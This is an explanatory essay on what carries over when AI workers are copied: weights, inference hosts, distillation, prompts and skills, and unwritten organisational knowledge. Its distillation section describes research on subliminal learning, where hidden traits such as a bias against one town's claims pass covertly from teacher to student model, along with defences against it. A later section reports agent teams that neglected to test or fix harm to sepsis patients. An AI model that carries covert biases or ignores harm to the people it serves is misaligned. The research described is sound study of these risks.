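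After Moonshot fixed its formatting code, K2 made about 1,000 valid tool calls on vLLM. More than 300 others were still invalid, partly because the model called tools that were not available for that request. Moonshot's service has a component called the Enforcer that prevents this, and vLLM had no equivalent.

Moonshot AI's 2026 follow-up, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, says that differences between hosts are widespread, and that many odd test scores came from wrong settings, such as the one for how randomly the model picks its tokens. Moonshot now offers six tests, each aimed at particular faults. One makes the model write very long answers, because short ones can hide the damage done when a host stores the weights less precisely to save memory. A host that does this is no longer running an exact copy. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Moonshot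 also lets hosts try new models before their release, so its own service acts as a template for them.

### Faults at the source

The developer of a model can also run it badly. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three types of chips. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces complaints from August and early September 2025 to three faults:

- **Routing.** From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change to how Anthropic spread the load raised the share to 16% at its peak on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server.
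- **Corrupted output.** From August 25, a wrong setting on one type of chip sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English replies, and computer code contained obvious errors.
- **A hidden bug.** Also in late August, new code for picking tokens exposed an error in other software. The model's most probable next token sometimes dropped out of consideration altogether.

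The last fault shows how causal ambiguity can affect the equipment around a model. In December 2024 engineers added a workaround for a smaller problem. They removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. The chemists who made Fogbank similarly lost a useful impurity because nobody knew what it did.

Anthropic's regular tests did not catch the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different chips, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that outside developers pointed to the difficulty of running one service on three kinds of hardware. Anthropic has since made its tests more sensitive and runs them continuously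 on the servers that customers use.

Two other changes caused problems with Claude Code in the spring of 2026, before Anthropic asked it for shorter replies. In March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten users' waits, and many users found the agent less intelligent. Another change was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic says that its underlying service was unaffected, so the weights were presumably the same throughout, and checking them alone would not have revealed either problem.

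### Why repeated runs differ

Even when everything works properly, the same weights can give different answers to the same question. Models usually pick their tokens partly at random, but a user can set the randomness (called the temperature) to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

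The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds 1230 and 4 first, it gets 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1230 + 8 = 1238, which it rounds to 1240. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects their results.

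Thinking Machines found that the order in which chips add numbers varies mainly because of how busy the server is. Many people had thought the cause was that parts of a chip finish their work at unpredictable times. A server handles requests in batches, and the order of addition depends on the size of the batch. This can slightly change the results. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. So an insurance company's answer about a claim can depend on how many other people are using the same server.

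With software that keeps the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. But in a test on a smaller model, the software lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42, even after some improvements. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and type of chips matter too, and that early rounding differences can change a reasoning model's line of thought and affect its accuracy.

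One copy of a model might say Feynman was born in Queens and another might say New York City, but for most purposes the difference doesn't matter. It matters more when one copy would pay a borderline insurance claim and another would send it to an investigator. The company could run such claims several times and give a person any that get different answers.

None of these faults and variations changes the weights. When a clerk learns a routine badly and trains a successor, the successor learns the bad version, and errors can build up over the years. A model on a faulty server also does bad work, but the next copy comes from the same file and doesn't inherit the fault. In the Price equation, Δz is still zero for whatever is in the weights. The company can restore the skill by fixing the server, as long as nobody has used the bad output to train another model.

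### Learning from another model's output

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher, usually to get a smaller, cheaper model that can do much of what the teacher does. An insurance company might also distill a model because its supplier sells access but keeps the weights. The student has to learn the skill itself, so distillation is more like an apprenticeship than copying a file.

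In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that a student can learn something that its training data do not seem to contain. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, who repeated the experiment, describe it like this:

1. The researchers instruct the teacher to love cats, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
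2. They throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. They train a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student starts as the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it names cats more often than it did before.

The same thing happened when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning. But Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models whose training had started from different random weights. To explain this, they showed mathematically that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, learning to imitate any of the teacher's output tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's.

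Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured how an instruction to love an animal changes the teacher's internal activity, which at any moment is a long list of values. They took the average activity with that instruction and subtracted the average with a neutral one, which gave the direction in which the instruction pushes the teacher. Training on the numbers the teacher wrote pushed the student in a similar direction. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students learned almost nothing about the animal. This also helped explain why some preferences never transferred. Pushing the model directly toward raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs did not make it name them, and neither did training on the numbers.

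The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% when given none. The rate before training was 9%. These students were trained by adjusting only a small add-on to the model, which is a common way to save money. When the researchers trained all of the model's weights instead, the effect also disappeared.

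Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) dispute part of this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They found subliminal learning in Pythia, a small model, even when they trained all of its weights, and also between different models. For each pairing, they counted the students that were more likely to name the teacher's favorite animal than any student in a comparison group whose teachers had no such preference.

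| Teacher and student | Students above the whole comparison group | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, training data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

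A shared base model helps a great deal but is not necessary. Some of the largest gains between different models may not occur in practice, because they came after so much training that the student's general use of language got worse.

How often the teacher uses each number explains part of the effect. Tang and colleagues counted these frequencies and made new lists that matched them but had no other pattern. Students trained on the new lists showed 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. A teacher with a preference for bears may use some numbers slightly more often than usual, and a person reading the lists has no reason to connect those numbers with bears.

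Developers can also train the student on the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token, which contain far more information than the token the teacher picks. With this method, students built from the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings.

Distillation also brings back the problem of absorptive capacity. Tang and colleagues saved versions of Pythia from different points in its training and used them as teachers and students. A version from 2,000 steps into training could pass a preference on to later versions but picked up almost nothing from them. As with branches of a firm, the ability to teach something is separate from the ability to learn it.

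An insurance company that distills its fraud model may therefore pass on habits that nobody recorded. If the teacher model rates claims from a certain town as more suspicious, the student model may do the same even if every mention of the town is deleted from the training data. There is much less evidence that useful tacit skill passes on in this way, because these experiments tested simple preferences for animals, trees and colors, and judging a suspicious claim takes far more than a preference. The student may also get a different trait from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that traits form clusters and that a teacher's preference for one thing can show up in the student as a preference for another.

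A company that has the weights can avoid this uncertainty by copying them, because it gets all of the model's habits and can test the original for the bad ones. If it has to distill, it may be able to screen the student. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that detects and blocks a hidden trait without knowing what the trait is. The method worked on the one model tested, but it assumes that the trait shows up in the same way across tasks, so it might miss a bias that affects only claims from one town.

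## Can prompts and instruction files carry what an organization has learned?

Copying a model's weights copies whatever the model learned in training. But a company that rents a general-purpose model gets the same one as its competitors, and the weights contain little about the company's customers or way of doing things, so it usually has to describe these to the model in writing.

### What organizations write for their agents

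A standing prompt goes to the model with every request. It might describe the company, set the tone of replies and list what the agent may not promise. Programmers also keep instruction files alongside their code, often named AGENTS.md, that give the commands for running tests, the house style and an overview of the folders. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 open-source projects that have one.

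A skill is a folder of procedures for one kind of task. It has a main file of instructions and may also contain scripts, templates and worked examples. The agent first sees only the skill's name and a one-line description, and loads the rest if a task seems to need it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills online, possibly including duplicates, compared with 37,000 in January 2026.

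Prompts and instruction files contain explicit knowledge, so a computer can copy it perfectly. But if whoever wrote them left something out, it will be missing from every copy too.

### The September refunds

Suppose a company sells science kits, mostly to schools, and gives its support agent this policy: "Refund any order the customer returns unopened within 30 days of delivery. After that, offer store credit."

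Schools order in June, before their budgets expire, and don't open the boxes until September. The support team therefore always counted a school's 30-day refund period from the start of term. Nobody wrote this down, because every new member of the team learned it in their first September. It was a local adaptation, a change that fits a practice to one setting. The agent and its thousand copies follow the written policy and refuse schools that the team would have refunded. Some schools complain, while others order from a competitor the following June without saying anything.

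One more sentence would fix the policy, so this is what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. The hard part is noticing that the sentence is missing. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* compares its Claude models to a brilliant new employee who doesn't know the company's norms, and suggests showing a prompt to a colleague with little context to see whether it confuses them. That test works well for finding unclear instructions, but the refund policy would pass because it is clear. The company would learn more by giving the agent last September's requests and comparing its decisions with the team's, which serve as a template.

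### Do skills help?

Li and colleagues gave agents 87 tasks, such as finding the places most at risk of flooding from river records. A program marked each attempt as passed or failed. They ran 18 combinations of model and scaffold on every task, three times with skills written by people and three times without. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

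On the flood task, agents without a skill improvised their own statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that gave the US Geological Survey's standard method and the exact commands for it, they passed 68.5% of the time.

These results probably overstate how much a company should expect its own skills to help. Li and colleagues rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They also picked unusually good skills, averaging 10.1 out of 12 on their quality scale, compared with 6.2 for skills in general. Even so, skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, in some cases by prescribing an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked. Longer instructions were not better either. The tasks with the longest documentation gained only 0.7 points, though there were only five such tasks.

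Experts can also misjudge what an agent needs to know. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) reused some of these skills and found that several covered things agents could already do and missed the difficult part of the task. The skill for a travel-planning task mainly explained how to run some scripts, which a capable agent could work out by reading them. Similarly, the physicists who helped each other build lasers had trouble when the expert didn't realize what the learner was missing.

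### Can models write their own skills?

Li and colleagues also had three agents write skills for themselves. Each agent wrote a skill in one session, without seeing the human version, and used it to attempt the task in a fresh session. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skill. In the benchmark's first version, which *SoK* (2026) summarizes, the average drop was only 1.3 points.

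The content of the skills may not have caused the drop. In 10 of 12 runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never opened or mentioned the skill it had been given. A skill the agent didn't open can't have misled it, so part of the drop remains unexplained. In another case, the agent's skill treated the measurements in a 3D scan as millimeters, and both runs that relied on it got an object's mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. But the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept millimeters as well.

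Models do much better when a program keeps revising the skill. *Skill∞* (2026) presents a method that starts from a generic skill and improves it automatically. On the same benchmark, agents passed 60.7% of the time with the resulting skills, 56.4% with human-written ones, 45.5% with none and 42.9% with skills they had simply written for themselves. Models can therefore produce useful written procedures, at least where a program can check whether a task succeeded. A company that wanted to improve its refund instructions this way would need a record of correct decisions, including some from September.

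### Instruction files for programming agents

Gloaguen and colleagues tested AGENTS.md files on two sets of programming tasks. One was an established set of 300 tasks from popular projects that had no such files, so the agents wrote the files. The other was a new set of 138 tasks from 12 less well-known projects whose developers had written their own files. Four agents attempted every task with and without a file.

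Files written by a model lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the established set and 2 points on the new one, but both differences could easily be chance. Files written by developers raised it by 2.4 points, which could also be chance. The developers' files beat the models' files by more than chance would readily explain. The models' files also raised the cost of running the agents by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

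The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a program that installs software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With a file they also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. But the folder overviews, which most of the files included, did not help agents find the relevant code sooner.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models on 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one. For OpenAI's Codex, the figures were 58.8% and 56.9%. With so few tasks, the study would have missed even a 30-point effect almost half the time. In the near-successes Khatri examined, the agent had usually made an engineering mistake that no fact in the file would have prevented.

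One warning did seem to change how an agent worked. The warning, in one project's file, was that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per attempt, compared with 3.7 without it, and finished in nearly a quarter less time. Khatri noticed this only afterwards, on five tasks, and Codex showed no such change. Still, one would expect such an effect, because an agent can't tell how slow the tests are by reading the code.

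### Why the results differ

In both *SkillsBench* and *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, instructions written by people worked better than those a model wrote in one go. Their results differ on whether written instructions help at all, probably in large part because the tasks were different. Li and colleagues chose tasks that required a specialist procedure and gave the agent a skill for that kind of task. An AGENTS.md file has to serve every task in a project, and much of its content is already in the code. Even in *SkillsBench*, skills helped less with software engineering (11.6 points) than with natural science (28.8).

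Gloaguen and colleagues' measure of success also leaves out much of what such files are for. Many of the original task descriptions were too vague to test, so a model rewrote them with precise specifications. A model also wrote most of the tests and was told to accept any solution to the task as described, so an agent could break the project's conventions and still pass. A company that cares about its conventions has more reason to write them down than these success rates indicate.

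### The same instructions in another scaffold

An instruction file has no effect until a scaffold puts it in the model's prompt. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven programming agents ("harness" is another word for scaffold), describes several ways scaffolds do this. Mistral Vibe includes the main AGENTS.md file in the prompt but adds files from subfolders only when the agent reads something there. Hermes looks for several file names in order and uses the first it finds. It also scans that file for signs of an attack and blocks the whole file if it detects any. If a company moves its instructions to another agent, some of them may therefore never reach the model.

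Li and colleagues tested three models both in their makers' own scaffolds and in OpenHands, an open-source one:

| Model | Scaffold | Passed without skills | Passed with skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19 |
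| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 16 |

Opus did about equally well in both scaffolds without skills, but 8 points better in Claude Code when given the same skills in both. Each pass rate has a margin of error of about 6 points, so no single comparison is conclusive. However, all three models gained more from skills in their makers' scaffolds.

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether agents followed a bank's rules of conduct in 156 cases. A small version of Qwen 3.8 handled 93.6% of the cases correctly in a scaffold with a reviewer, but only 82.1% when it had to search for the policy. A small DeepSeek model did about equally well in all five scaffolds. For some models, then, a policy in a searchable folder is a poor substitute for one in the prompt. An agent that sees no reason to doubt the 30-day rule may never search for an exception.

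Scaffolds may matter less for stronger models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published scores on a programming test. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 23.2% to 38.8% of the tasks depending on the scaffold, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved 73.2% to 77.6%. But different groups reported these scores, and the test may not be typical. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four recent models on scientific work in both Claude Code and Codex, and neither scaffold was consistently better.

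### The same prompt with another model

A company may keep its prompts for years but replace its model every few months. The text stays the same, but the new model may respond to it differently. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, call this problem "model drifting" and measure it as a gap:

gap = A(new model, old model's best prompt) − A(new model, its own best prompt)

A is the share of tasks the model solves with that prompt. On a set of short programming problems, OpenAI's o3 solved 92.3% with a prompt meant for the older GPT-4o and 98.4% with the best prompt Wang and colleagues found for o3, a gap of −6.1 points.

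By this definition the gap can never be positive, because no prompt can beat the best one, so only its size is informative. The gap can be small compared with what a company gains from a better model. On a set of hard competition problems, GPT-4o solved 5.5%. With the same prompt, o3 solved 48.6%, and with a prompt tuned for o3, it solved 58.8%. A company that switched to o3 and kept its old prompt would have got most of the improvement.

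That doesn't hold for every switch, since a company may also move to a cheaper or weaker model. Later tests of moving prompts between models have had mixed results:

- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved prompts among 11 models. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average compared with the receiving model's usual prompt. A prompt could also work when moved from one model to another but not in the opposite direction.
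- *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts down to the parts that mattered for one model. The short versions usually worked on other models too, but one that suited a Qwen model failed on all five of the others.

Some parts of a prompt transfer between models more easily than others. Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, studied prompts that extract facts, such as a laptop's screen size, from Amazon's product listings. They found that the definitions and decision rules worked reliably across models, while the instructions about output format often had to change. If someone at the science kit company does write down the September rule, it will probably still work with the next model, even if the formatting instructions do not.

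### Corrections that outlive the fault

Prompts also accumulate corrections for one model's bad habits. According to Anthropic's advice to its customers, some earlier Claude models used their tools too rarely, so people wrote instructions like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool". Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to standing prompts and may use the tool too often if given such wording. Anthropic's *Migration guide* advises customers switching to Claude Opus 5 to remove instructions to double-check work, because the model already does this and the instructions make it check too much.

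A new model may also need corrections that its predecessor did not. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* says that Opus 4.7 calls tools less often and hands less work to helper agents than earlier models, so users who want more of either have to ask for it.

Anthropic's own prompts had the same problem. Claude Code's standing prompt used to tell the model to write no comments in its code by default, because older models' comments were often wrong. Anthropic accepted this rule even though some users wanted comments and some complicated code needed them. Newer models are better at judging when comments are needed, and the prompt now asks them to match the surrounding code. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed more than 80% of this prompt for its newest models at the time, with no measurable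 loss on its coding tests.

Nothing in a prompt marks which lines correct for an old model and which record what the organization has learned. Suppose the support agent's prompt contains the line "never give a date for the refund". Someone may have added it because an early model made up dates, or because one bank the schools use is unpredictable. If that person has left, the company faces causal ambiguity about its own instructions, because it can't tell which reason applies.

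Comparing copies of the agent with and without a line helps only if the tests include cases where the line matters. If the company deletes the September rule and tests the agent on orders from March, it will find no loss. Anthropic's internal tests likewise missed the harm done by its limit on the length of Claude's replies.

Writing down the reason for each rule would help. Anthropic recommends this because a model can generalize from the explanation. For example, a model told that a speech program will read its replies aloud can work out that it should avoid ellipses and anything else the program can't pronounce. People who edit the prompt later can also use the reason to judge when the rule is no longer needed. Someone tidying up the prompt might well cut "Count a school's 30 days from the start of term" because it looks arbitrary, but they are less likely to if the next sentence explains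 that schools don't open their boxes until September.

### Will stronger models make this unnecessary?

One reply is that better models need fewer instructions and can rewrite the old ones themselves. Anthropic's shorter prompt supports the first claim. Its *Prompting Claude Opus 5* also supports it, reporting that the model works well with prompts written for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, although some habits need adjusting. Anthropic sells these models and has an interest in making upgrades sound easy, but it also publishes long lists of things to change.

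The results in *SkillsBench* are less favorable to this reply. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate without skills and still gained 16 to 20 points from them. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, and they may already know some of the procedures, such as a standard method for estimating floods that is in textbooks.

The evidence on rewriting is mixed. Venkataraman and colleagues' program adapted prompts to new models about as well as experts did, with 97% less manual work. One small model working from text alone scored 75.1% with a standard prompt, 76.5% with the program's version and 76.6% with an expert's. But in *PromptBridge*, OpenAI's tool for improving prompts lowered o3's score on the competition problems from 48.6% to 31.9%, while Wang and colleagues' method raised it to 56.4%. Gloaguen and colleagues found that stronger models did not consistently write better instruction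 files for weaker ones.

These programs had test results to work from, or at least a prompt that already contained the necessary knowledge. Anthropic's shorter prompt differs because it covers general programming, where a good model can often work out what to do without instructions. Anthropic now advises customers to leave out of their instruction files what Claude can see for itself and to focus on "gotchas", the surprising facts about a particular project. The September rule is a gotcha only to outsiders, while the support team, who would have to write it down, see it as one of the most obvious things about the job.

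A stronger model might infer that the policy is incomplete, since a school is unlikely to open a delivery in July, and check with a person before refusing the refund. If it could read the records of past refunds, it might work out the rule. But a copy with only the written policy and nobody to ask can at best guess that there is an exception, and it cannot find out that the team counted from the start of term.

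## What stays behind in the original workplace when AI workers are copied?

The support agent's copy might have worked out the September rule if it had also received the records of past refunds. A company that wants a good copy may therefore have to copy much more than the agent. Suppose the science kit company runs its American support with 30 agents, all on the same model, and wants a second operation for schools in Australia. The agents answer questions, arrange replacements and issue refunds. Four people review any refund above $500 and any case an agent is unsure about. The agents' software can run on servers anywhere, so the second site is mostly a new set of people, firms and goods that the agents deal with.

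### Taking inventory

| Part of the operation | Copy, rebuild or only one? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Copy | Another host may run them differently |
| Prompts and skills | Copy | Some lines suit only American schools |
| Memory (notes the agents saved while working) | Copy | Many notes are about particular people and places |
| Tools | Copy the software, rebuild the connections | The Australian warehouse has a different ordering system |
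| Permissions | Rebuild | A new bank has to authorize the refunds |
| Data | Copy the old records, collect new ones | The old records contain no Australian customers |
| Human reviewers | Only one of each | New reviewers do not know the old ones' standards |
| Customers | Only one of each | Australian schools have no history with the company |
| Suppliers | Only one of each | The factory that makes the kits can't double its output overnight |

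An AI worker's weights are easy to copy. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs use the term "machine-tacit knowledge" for what machines know but cannot tell, and point out that copying the weights transfers it between machines. They also suggest that employees who know their own firm well enough to add context to an AI's work may become particularly valuable. The science kit company's four reviewers are such employees.

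Memory looks as easy to move as the weights, because it is only a folder of text. Suppose the American agents have saved these notes:

- The motor in the circuits kit will not turn until the customer pulls out a plastic tab.
- Mr. Ortiz at Lincoln High orders everything twice by mistake in August.
- Term starts in early September.

The note about the motor is as useful in Australia as in the United States, and the note about Mr. Ortiz is useless there but harmless. The note about term is harmful because Australian schools start their year in late January. The American team adapted to the local school year to give schools a fair chance to open their boxes. In Australia, a copied agent that still counts a school's 30 days from early September will let it return a December delivery until the following October, ten months later.

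Other files cause trouble because they refer to something that exists only once. If both sites have a stock list showing the same 50 microscopes, both can promise them to a school. If the copy includes the password for the American bank account, the Australian agents can issue refunds from the wrong account on their first day.

### Forty things nobody wrote down

The inventory includes only the parts that somebody thought to list. The American site may also depend on a warehouse clerk who corrects bad addresses before the labels print, or on a reviewer who follows the local news and knows which schools have flooded. Suppose the site has 40 of these unrecorded dependencies, and the company reproduces each one with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 survive is

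0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

Only about 13% of attempts would reproduce all 40 dependencies, although the average copy would lack just two. The company would have to reproduce each dependency with a probability of about 0.983 to have an even chance of a complete copy.

The calculation assumes that the dependencies survive or fail independently and that the site needs every one of them. Neither is very realistic. Several dependencies may rest on one person, so that the company gets all of them by hiring someone similar and otherwise loses them all. Many will also be conveniences that the site can do without, and the staff may notice and fix some of what is missing. These changes make a large difference:

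| Assumption | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| The site needs all 40, and they are independent | 13% |
| They form eight independent groups of five that survive or fail together | 66% |
| Any 38 of the 40 are enough | 68% |
| Only ten of them are essential | 60% |
| The site needs all 40, but the staff find and restore each missing one with a probability of 0.8 | 67% |

Grouping the dependencies leaves the average loss at two. It makes complete copies more common and incomplete ones worse, because a copy that loses anything loses at least five dependencies. Complete copies can also be rarer than they are when losses are independent. If every attempt lost exactly two dependencies, the average would be the same but no copy would be complete.

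These numbers are invented, and a real company would not know how many unrecorded dependencies it has. But the calculation shows why a company can reproduce nearly everything and still have a site that doesn't work, and why it helps so much to have people who can tell what is missing.

### What experienced developers knew about their own code

Software projects also depend on knowledge that nobody wrote down, and METR, an organization that tests AI systems, has measured how well AI tools help people who have that knowledge. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list tasks they already wanted to do on projects they knew well, having worked on them for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. For each of 246 tasks, the researchers randomly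 decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet built in.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible reasons and found evidence for five, one of which was that the AI lacked the developers' undocumented knowledge of the code. One developer said that the model did not know a certain line was being kept because of a "weird case of backwards compatibility". Another compared the AI to a new contributor and complained that it made its changes in the wrong place.

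The evidence for this reason is only what the developers reported, and they had been wrong about whether AI slowed them down. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best, which supports the reason somewhat. But experts need less help on familiar tasks, so this would probably happen even if working on the code required no tacit knowledge. The AI also sometimes supplied information the developer lacked. One developer learned from it about a function in his own project's tests that he "didn't even know existed".

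The slowdown has probably disappeared since then. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. Those ten took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the newcomers 4% less, though both margins of error include zero. METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% kept some tasks out of the experiment for that reason. It seems more likely that newer tools could find more of the developers' undocumented knowledge in the code, or do well enough without it, than that the developers had written it all down in the meantime.

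METR's later measurements point the same way but have less to do with unwritten knowledge. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated, at the median, that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. METR doubts that the gains are this large, partly because its own staff, who know how people overestimated AI's help before, gave the lowest estimates. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. Those who worked with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had the same task, so nobody had an advantage from years on the project.

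In all of these studies, a person worked alongside the AI. When a developer knew why a certain line of code had to stay and the AI did not have that information, the developer spent some time correcting it. A copied site may not have that person, and then nobody will make the correction.

### The people who steer and check

Even where AI does most of the work, people may still do a lot of steering. By October 2026, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Copying only the agents would leave those people behind.

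The 88% figure includes steering whether or not it drew on knowledge that only those people had. An engineer who tells an agent which feature to build next is steering, but another engineer might do that equally well. The share of changes that depended on somebody's unwritten knowledge may therefore be much smaller.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compares models with employees more directly. The research institute Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the institute's standard for its staff. This may be partly because the models lacked context, but they may also have lacked skill, a problem that would be no worse at a second site than at the first.

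People can also limit how much a company gains from having more agents. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents made programmers more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. Human review became a bottleneck, as reviews took longer and more changes needed revision.

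The support operation would have the same problem. Suppose its four reviewers handle 200 difficult cases a day, and the Australian agents produce another 200. The company can give all 400 cases to the same four people, who would probably handle them with less care, or it can hire four more. It could start 30 more agents in an afternoon, but new reviewers would need a whole school year to learn what was normal for each month.

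### Identical agents in different roles

An agent's conduct also depends on the other agents around it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. The team had a project manager, which divided the work among eight programmers. The job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both with the data provided, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

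The teams' programs generally missed more cases. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models did not always have larger gaps. On the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

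Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Each agent kept to its own part of the program, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program or fix the harm they found. Across the five models, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4 after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it.

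This analysis cannot prove that the missing checks caused the gap. Another Claude model classified what each agent had done from the transcripts, with access to each program's final results. It had to quote evidence for each judgment, but the information that a program had missed many patients may still have influenced which behaviors it identified. On the news task, the same behavior consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

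The experiments with different team structures are better evidence. Letting the agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. The most effective structure had the manager write a safety document for the whole program and put one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change anyone's code. This brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent on the sepsis task. It also worked well on the news task, except with Opus 4.6, where it closed only part of the gap. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

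The science kit company can easily copy its agents' roles, tools and connections, because the researchers' scaffold keeps them in a single file. But whoever oversees the whole operation at the American site may be a human, or may not officially have that job. Suppose one of the reviewers adds up the day's refunds every evening because she once caught a fraud that way. If the company copies the agents to Australia and she stays in America, each Australian agent may handle its own cases correctly while nobody checks the total.

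The company also can't assume that a small test will predict how the full site behaves. If it tests one agent in Australia, is satisfied and then installs 30, the 30 will form a different organization from the one it tested, even though the weights are the same.

### Copying the whole machine

Undocumented knowledge may still be stored on a company's computers. If someone changed a setting three years ago and told nobody, the setting is still there. A snapshot copies everything on a machine's disk, including programs, settings, databases and logs, so nobody has to know which parts matter. If the early laser builders could have copied a working laser this way, the copy would have included the short wire, whether or not they knew it mattered.

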